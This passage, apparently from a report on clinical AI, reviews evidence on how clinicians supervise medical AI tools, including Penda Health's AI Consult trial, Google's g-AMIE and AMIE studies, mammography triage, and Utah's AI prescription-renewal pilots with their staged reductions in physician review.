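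The ranking put some pressure on officers' autonomy. They could reject any alert, but each unresolved red alert worsened their score, even when the officer was right. An officer who cared about the ranking would therefore have had a reason to follow an alert they disagreed with. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections even after the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

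The officers may also have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which an officer's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the other group. This is the opposite of deskilling, at least over 11 weeks. However, GPT-4o did the scoring, so part of the improvement may have come from officers learning to write notes that it rated highly.

The main result is open to a similar doubt, because officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and a physician reading a fuller note may find less to criticize even if the patient received the same care. The raters also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyze the results.

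OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) credits the results to a capable model, a design that suited clinicians' work, and Penda's effort to get officers to use it, and says that model performance is "no longer the limiting factor". The study's own data suggest otherwise. Physician raters still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% where the last check of the treatment was green. After a final red alert, the rates were 46.2% for diagnosis and 68.1% for treatment. The colors were therefore informative, but a green result was weak evidence that the officer had made no mistake.

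Two deaths during the study show why it matters that clinicians see the alerts. In the comparison group, where AI Consult ran silently, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had raised several red alerts that the officer could not see. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and Penda could not tell whether the officer had seen them.

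In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated by officers with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by officers without it, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up questions.

### The randomized trial

A trial designed to measure patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

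The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which events counted as failures.

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
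|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were an estimated 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). However, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

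Accounts of the trial can therefore seem contradictory. NPR reports a statistically non-significant 23% decrease in treatment failures, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%.

The likely explanation is that the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The researchers assigned officers, not patients, to groups, and some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than the other. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

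A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Higher-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The AI tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic. It looks harmful in the combined figures only because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures were more common. The researchers' adjustment removes this distortion by, roughly, comparing patients within the same clinic. They also adjusted for differences in officers' skill and in the patients they see.

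The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not show that AI Consult helped. Its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the trial is consistent with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The raw difference does not show harm either, because a gap of eight failures among more than 9,000 patients could easily arise by chance.

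Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool. However, the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 separate confirmations.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would have been an unusually large effect for software that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

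AI Consult did not appear to cause serious harm. Seventeen patients in the comparison group and 14 in the AI group died or went to the hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. With so few events, the trial could not rule out rare harms.

Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and neither it nor OpenAI had a role in the analysis.

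### Good alerts, poor responses

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573, and not at all in 232. The experts judged the officer's decision about the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

The usual problem was probably that officers acted on only part of an alert. For example, an officer might correct a dose but not order the test that the alert also recommended. Officers rejected only 232 alerts outright, so even if every one of those rejections was unjustified, at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed some or all of the advice.

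Some of these decisions may have been better than they looked. An officer might have known, but not recorded, that a test was unavailable or that the patient could not pay for it. Still, it is hard to explain a rate as high as 71.6% this way. Doctors also override drug alerts because most are irrelevant, but here the experts thought the great majority of the advice was sound.

Because most alerts were sound, Penda may gain more from finding out why officers stop halfway than from improving the model or raising the alert threshold. The 2025 study suggests that coaching helps, but the trial added no incentives or enforcement to make officers use the tool.

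### Why better notes did not lead to measurably healthier patients

Independent physicians also assessed the records of 2,000 visits in the trial. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Several plausible reasons could explain why patients' outcomes did not show a similar improvement.

Many patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's release that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better on their own. Diagnosing a cold more accurately may improve the record without shortening the cold. Only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure, which left little room for improvement.

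Better notes can also make the change in care look larger than it was, because officers could copy parts of AI Consult's suggestions into the record without treating the patient much differently. The trial's results for specific conditions support this suspicion. The groups did not differ clearly in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real difference.

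The trial may also have missed benefits that take longer to appear. If Njeri had sent the baby home, his heart defect might not have caused obvious trouble within two weeks. A missed diagnosis counted as a treatment failure only if the follow-up revealed it.

Care in the comparison group was probably not typical of care without AI. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them feedback. Officers with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could learn from one another. Because the trial began so soon after the earlier study, some officers in the comparison group may have had weeks of practice with AI Consult. If they kept what they had learned, the two groups would have been more alike.

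Patients' own reports have a different weakness, because a tool that improves care by preventing unnecessary prescriptions could make those reports worse. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A patient who expects an antibiotic but correctly doesn't get one may be less satisfied than a patient who gets one needlessly.

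The trial did find one practical gain. Antibiotic spending was about $0.15 lower per patient with AI Consult, while the model cost about $0.04 per patient to run. Those figures exclude the cost of building the tool, connecting it to the EHR and supporting the staff who use it.

### How g-AMIE prepares a case for approval

Google's g-AMIE stands for "guardrailed" Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. It is a version of AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Its designers start from the rule that a licensed professional must be responsible for an individual's diagnosis and treatment. The AI therefore collects the information, and a physician decides later what to tell the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the steps:

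1. The AI asks the patient about their symptoms and history by text. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it keeps to itself, and asks further questions to distinguish between them.
2. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient, the agent rewrites it.
3. The AI summarizes what it has heard, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
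4. Another agent writes a clinical note, including a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. A physician opens the case in a "clinician cockpit", which shows the conversation, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation instead.

This arrangement keeps a human in the loop, because no advice reaches the patient without a physician's approval. The physician can review the conversation when convenient instead of supervising it live, but the patient has to wait for advice. When one patient asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities.

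### The simulation with 60 cases

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios played by actors. For comparison, the actors took the same scenarios to early-career primary care physicians and to a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These clinicians also worked by text, withheld advice and wrote a note for approval. More experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing who or what had conducted the interviews.

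Raters found that g-AMIE kept to the limit on advice in 90% of scenarios, compared with 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for the physicians. g-AMIE's apparent breaches were mild. In one, it suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Whether that counts as individual advice is debatable, and when three people labeled replies from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time.

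The AI also gathered more information, covering 64% of the warning signs listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. According to an AI grader, the AI's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the other clinicians.

These differences do not show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians at ordinary consultations. Doctors do not usually interview patients by typing, and they learn to discuss possible diagnoses as they go. The clinicians had no training in this way of working, which the researchers designed around the AI's abilities.

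Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the comparison is indirect. A spoken visit may also be quicker than a typed one, and a physician who requests a follow-up must spend more time on the case. In interviews, reviewers said that reading and editing g-AMIE's notes took considerable effort, partly because the notes were long.

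### When editing made the diagnosis worse

The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after editing. The percentages correspond to these numbers of cases:

| Effect of the review on g-AMIE's diagnoses | Scenarios (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Better | 4 |
| No change in quality | 43 |
| Worse | 13 |

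Physicians spoiled about three diagnoses for each one they improved. The same reviewers improved 12 of the 60 diagnoses written by early-career physicians and 10 of those written by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The earlier model of review predicts this pattern, because weaker drafts leave more to correct.

Part of the decline may be statistical. A draft with a very high rating has little room to improve, and a second rating is likely to be lower even if the edit was harmless. Reviewers also shortened g-AMIE's notes, often by removing the reasons for the diagnosis. They may have been writing for readers other than the raters, and they had general instructions but no training in supervising an AI system.

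Reviewers' edits improved the follow-up recommendations, added urgent referrals, and corrected details that the AI had fabricated or recorded incorrectly. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician could catch that mistake by comparing the note with the conversation.

Reviewers may have done better at correcting facts than at improving diagnoses because they could check the facts against the conversation. They had not met the patient, so they had no extra information about the diagnosis. Several said they wanted an easier way to ask the patient a question, which would have let them add new information as well as a second opinion on the same text.

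### AMIE in a real clinic

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have since tested AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). AMIE itself told patients about possible diagnoses, with a warning to discuss them with their clinician, so the study did not test g-AMIE's central safeguard.

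Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation by screen sharing and could stop it if the patient was in distress or at risk of harm. Afterwards, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician at the appointment received the conversation and a summary.

In the study, which *The Lancet* published in October 2026, the supervisors never had to stop a conversation. That is encouraging, but TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination (an invented or false statement) and five cases in which supervisors provided clinical clarification. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because the clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded people who were pregnant or seeking mental health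 care.

AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. That diagnosis was among the first three suggestions for 75% of patients and came first for 56%. Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but considered the clinicians' more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could examine their patients and consult their full records, which AMIE could not.

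Many clinicians had seen AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnosis, so the comparison between AMIE and the clinicians was not fully independent. Seeing the suggestions may also have made AMIE look more accurate. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement that AMIE's list could have influenced. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases than in the 46 that a test had confirmed.

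Clinicians completed surveys about 60 of the visits, and in 16 of these they had not had a chance to see AMIE's conversation with the patient or the summary. The study team had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the EHR. Of the other 44 visits, clinicians said AMIE helped them prepare for 33 and may have changed their approach in 25, according to Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future*. Some said they could spend less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking what the patient had told AMIE and discussing what to do.

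Showing patients the diagnoses first also had a drawback. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that one clinician worried the mention of lymphoma, a cancer, had made a patient anxious. Under g-AMIE's rules, a physician could have removed or explained it, but the patient would also have lost the chance to think about the possibilities before the appointment.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved care or saved time. Because a physician watched every conversation, the study almost certainly used more physician time overall. A randomized study would be a better test, and Google is running one nationwide with Included Health, a US virtual care company, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

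### Which arrangement suits which problem

| | AI Consult | g-AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The clinical officer | The AI |
| Who reviews | The AI, after which the officer decides whether to change anything | A physician, who approves, edits or asks for a follow-up |
| What the reviewer sees | Only what the officer has typed | The full conversation, a draft note and a draft message, but not the patient |
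| Effect on clinicians' time | Visits had a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it in the 2025 study, but 11 minutes in both groups in the trial | About 40% less physician time than a typed consultation |
| Typical failure | The AI misses an error, or the officer acts on only part of a sound alert | The physician approves a mistake or replaces a good diagnosis with a worse one |

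AI Consult has been tested in a randomized trial with thousands of real patients, while g-AMIE has only been tested in a simulation, so the evidence for AI Consult is stronger. A simulation can show that reviewers changed good diagnoses, but not how many patients would have been harmed.

AI Consult makes better use of what the clinician knows. The officer has examined the patient before the AI comments, and can reject an alert that makes no sense for that person. The officer also commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment of it, although earlier alerts about the history may already have influenced that diagnosis. However, the AI has access only to what the officer records, so it cannot flag that a child is struggling to breathe if the officer does not notice or write it down.

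Having the AI check the clinician is also safer when something goes wrong. If AI Consult misses an error or an officer ignores an alert, the patient receives roughly the same care as without the tool. The main new danger is that the officer follows bad advice. About 4% of the red alerts in the trial were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. With g-AMIE, the AI's draft becomes the patient's care unless the physician changes it, so any error the physician misses reaches the patient.

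The argument for g-AMIE is that it could improve access to care. AI Consult needs a clinician throughout every visit, so it cannot help someone who cannot get an appointment. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in wealthy countries. If a physician could review more interviews than they could conduct in the same time, more people could get a physician's opinion. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI may have its biggest impact on timely access to care.

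That benefit depends on physicians reviewing quickly, which makes the quality of their edits more important. A clinic could ask them to focus on what they can check, such as whether the note matches the conversation and whether the patient needs to be seen urgently. It could also borrow from AI Consult by having the software flag an edit that removes a likely diagnosis, leaving the physician to decide. That might have prevented some of the 13 harmful edits in the simulation, but it would give the physician another alert to read.

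## Deciding which cases need a clinician and when review can be reduced

Having a physician approve every case, as with g-AMIE, is practical for 60 simulated patients, but a large health system's software may produce thousands of summaries, flags and drafts a day.

### Too many outputs, too few reviewers

*As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on an April 2026 conference where health system leaders discussed the problem. Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer at Stanford Health Care, said that keeping a human in the loop is not always feasible or necessary. Physicians increasingly trust AI, he said, and will not check every summary and citation. Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, said that relying on people as the main safeguard is unsustainable because they are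 "terrible at vigilance" of algorithms and there are not enough of them.

Biro's simulation supports Adusumalli's point about vigilance, since most of the doctors missed each error planted among mostly sound drafts. Hiring more reviewers would not fix that, and many health systems expect to have fewer. An executive at Intermountain Health, a Utah health system, said up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

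Reducing review saves time spent checking the AI's findings, but clinicians still have to act on them and need appointments for the patients the AI flags. Staff at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia built a tool that searches the past year's MRI scans for missed neurological conditions, but Jefferson's chief information officer said the team was too small to handle the results. Before hospitals switch on a tool that reads heart scans, Pfeffer wants them to work out how many more cardiologists they would need.

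### Selective referral

Hospitals can save reviewers' time by sending them only the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong. This is selective referral, and it has four steps:

1. For each case, the AI gives an answer and an estimate of the probability that the answer is right.
2. The hospital sets a threshold for that estimate.
3. Answers above the threshold take effect without review, and a clinician decides the rest.
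4. Staff check a random sample of the unreferred cases and adjust the threshold if the estimates prove wrong.

Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 500 of them wrong. In this invented example, its confidence is a good guide to its errors:

| AI's confidence | Cases | Wrong answers | Cases reviewed to reach one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 500 | 230 | 2 |
| 80% to 95% | 1,500 | 180 | 8 |
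| 95% to 99% | 2,000 | 60 | 33 |
| 99% or more | 6,000 | 30 | 200 |

With a threshold of 95%, clinicians review 2,000 cases, which include 410 of the 500 wrong answers. At three minutes a case, this takes 100 hours instead of the 500 needed to review everything, but 90 wrong answers are sent out without review. Raising the threshold to 99% doubles the review time to 200 hours and reduces the number of unreviewed wrong answers to 30.

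Reviewing the last 6,000 cases could make care worse. The AI is right in 5,970 of them, so by the accuracy model described earlier, a clinician who changed 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones would add about 60 errors and correct at most 30.

This process depends on the AI being less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. If it were equally confident in both, referring 2,000 cases would catch only about 100 errors and leave 400, no better than picking cases at random. The hospital might not notice, because clinicians would have the same amount of work and would see fewer mistakes than before. Only the random check in step 4 would reveal the problem.

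If an AI reports 99% confidence when it is right 95% of the time, but its less confident answers are still less accurate, the hospital can compensate by raising the confidence threshold above which cases need less clinician review. A higher threshold won't catch mistakes that the AI reports with the same confidence as its correct answers. These mistakes are likely when a patient differs from those in the training data, or when the chart contains a false diagnosis that the AI has no way to detect.

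A model's confidence also doesn't measure how much harm an error would do. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue for extra checks on findings where a mistake would be most dangerous. They also propose that a stronger AI model examine doubtful cases first, so that fewer false alarms reach people. That saves time if the second model makes different mistakes from the first, but it could also remove a case that a clinician needed to see.

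### One radiologist or two

The best trial evidence for reducing review comes from breast screening. In European programs, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI risk score to decide whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of that result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

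| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Using one reader instead of two for every scan would reduce the work by 50%, so most scans must have had a single reader.

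The same press release says AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but that difference could be due to chance, since the trial's confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the result shows that the new arrangement was not much worse on this measure. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is stronger evidence of a benefit.

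Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and others might never have harmed the women who had them. Results from the next screening rounds should help to distinguish these two groups.

MASAI supports using AI to decide how much human attention a scan gets, but it did not test leaving scans unread by a radiologist, because at least one read every scan. It also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and used one AI system with one type of mammography machine, so other screening programs would need to check their own results.

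### Eye screening without a clinician's reading

Some software already gives results that no clinician has reviewed. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

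The trial behind the authorization enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The software detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and cleared about 90% of those without it. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, led the trial.

The authorization covered only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only use with a specified camera. It excluded pregnant women, in whom retinopathy can progress quickly, and patients with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision. The software does not screen for other eye diseases.

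A specialist examines everyone the software refers, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. Nobody routinely checks the patients it clears, who would include about one in eight people with the disease. Waiting a year is less dangerous with a slow disease than with a suspected stroke, and many people with diabetes would otherwise miss their eye examination. The case for letting the software work without clinician review therefore depends on how quickly the disease progresses and what care patients would otherwise get, as well as on accuracy.

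### Utah's renewal pilots

Utah reduces review as a tool treats more patients. The Doctronic pilot, which began around the start of 2026, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient photographs the medicine's label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. The AI then approves the renewal or refers the request to a physician. It cannot start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

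The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. They then review 5% to 10% of decisions each month. Early press reports said the first phase covered 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

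The difference matters because the list covers 191 drugs, so 250 patients is an average of little more than one per drug. The original list included vitamin D, the blood thinner apixaban, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. A good record of renewing vitamin D is little evidence that the AI can safely renew the other two.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). It promised that the second phase would begin only after the first had shown consistent safety, and said the state could change or cancel the pilot. HealthDay reports that the state later dropped two drugs from the list.

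TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, its percentages would look like this:

| AI's decision | Physician's opinion | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Refer to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Refer to a physician | Thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

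A second physician reviewed the renewals for which the first wanted more information. At least one of the two found the AI's decision appropriate for 97% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Neither physician would have approved the other 22 or so of the 720 renewals on the information the AI had gathered. Those renewals would not necessarily have hurt the patients, since a physician might only have wanted a recent blood test, but in the third phase most renewals like them would go out without anyone seeing them.

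The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reports of serious safety incidents, but it said the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first phase.

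Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with its software as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. In Utah's later pilot with Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion's software must also refer anyone who shows signs of suicidality or mania, or who is pregnant, regardless of its confidence level. If the two pilots measured agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% would fall below Legion's first threshold, and so would the more lenient 97%.

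### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's app goes further than the renewal pilots by starting treatment. It covers adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems. The AI refers a patient to a physician if its confidence is too low to recommend a treatment. The pilot also reduces review gradually.

After the stages described earlier, which cover the first 500 patients, physicians check only a sample. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes these checks as weekly, while HealthDay reports that they are monthly. With monthly checks, a fault introduced by a software update could go unnoticed for weeks longer.

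Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The company also met with the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Patients could get care sooner. Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, and 11 counties have no dermatologist.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's chief medical adviser, the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in internal tests. If that rate held, doctors would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions.

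### What 100 or 500 cases can rule out

If reviewers find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest plausible error rate, which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases reviewed | Highest plausible error rate if reviewers find none | If they find one |
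|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% | 0.38% |

If the AI makes no errors in its first 100 prescriptions, its true error rate could still be one in 33. After 500 prescriptions without an error, it could still be one in 167. That rate may be acceptable for a cream whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but not for a blood thinner. A serious harm that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among the first 500 patients.

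These limits also assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice half, finding no errors in 500 cases rules out only error rates above about 1.2%. The limits apply to later patients only if those patients resemble the ones reviewed, and early users of an acne app may be younger or healthier than later users.

Legion's numerical test is better than none, but a weaker system could pass it by luck. An AI that agrees with physicians 97% of the time would have about a one in eight chance of exceeding 98% agreement over 250 requests.

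Checking a sample of cases afterwards can detect a decline in performance, but it protects few individual patients. Suppose an app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update raises its error rate to 2%. A 10% sample would contain about two of the 20 wrong prescriptions, with a 13% chance of containing none. The other 18 or so patients would have to rely on a pharmacist to catch the error or notice it themselves.

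### Earning and losing autonomy

Zabolotnii and colleagues propose that clinical AI should gain authority in stages. It would first only monitor and raise alerts, then make recommendations that people review, and finally act on its own in a few clearly defined uses under supervision. Their framework is conceptual, so the difficult part is deciding what evidence justifies each step.

| Change | Evidence that could justify it | What should reverse it |
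|---|---|---|
| From silent running to drafts that a clinician approves | Accuracy on the hospital's own patients, including those unlike the training data | Accuracy below a limit set in advance |
| From approval to later review | Enough cases to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious errors, judged by independent reviewers | A serious preventable harm, or more errors than the limit allows |
| From reviewing everything to sampling | Patients do at least as well as under usual care, and random checks confirm the AI's confidence estimates | A drop in agreement, a major software update, or a new drug or patient group |

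Agreement with physicians is a convenient but imperfect measure. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may go along with it, so some should decide without seeing it. A company could also measure how many errors its reviewers catch by slipping known errors into the review queue and removing them before they reach a pharmacy.

It would be unreasonable to require perfect agreement with physicians, because physicians disagree with one another. In most of the Doctronic cases where the first physician wanted more information, the second did not. The company also says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than usual care even if it makes some mistakes. To show this, the same reviewers would have to judge ordinary renewals by the same standard, and the published results do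 not include that comparison.

An AI that has earned autonomy for one task may later be given others. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Doctronic's founders hope to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss, and Nolla's adviser would like it to treat patients from the age of 13. Each addition should start with full review, at least of cases involving the new drug or age group, because earlier cases provide no evidence about it.

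Utah's newer pilots have some of these safeguards. August AI, which will renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, will start with lower-risk drugs and have outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. It also needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. Requiring approval is better than reducing review automatically after a set number of patients, because a company that pays for physicians' time has a financial reason to want less review.

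Restoring review may be harder than reducing it. If a service issued 50,000 renewals a month, physicians would need 2,500 hours a month to check each one for three minutes. If the service no longer employed enough physicians, the only safe response to a serious fault would be to stop issuing renewals, and patients would need another way to get their medicine.

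## AI that patients use directly

In Utah's prescribing pilots, an agreement with the state sets how many of the AI's decisions a physician checks. When someone at home asks a general-purpose chatbot about chest pain, only that person checks the answer. In the past year, 32% of US adults used a chatbot for health information, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). The full results show that 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health (KFF, 2026).

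A later poll by KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. Clinicians are still a much more common source, with about eight in ten adults consulting one over the year, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzes 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that US users agreed to share. Health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten, and its share peaked at 5 and 6 in the morning, when most clinics are closed.

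### Access to records

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, makes it easier for patients to give an AI tool their medical history. It requires health systems to adopt standards for exporting and exchanging data, and to give patients free electronic access to their health information (Campos, 2025, *Generative AI as Third Agent*). A patient can download test results and doctors' notes and upload them to any chatbot, whether or not the hospital has approved it.

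Some chatbots now connect directly to patients' health records. OpenAI announced a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026 and began rolling it out across the United States in July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Most of them may not have connected any records.

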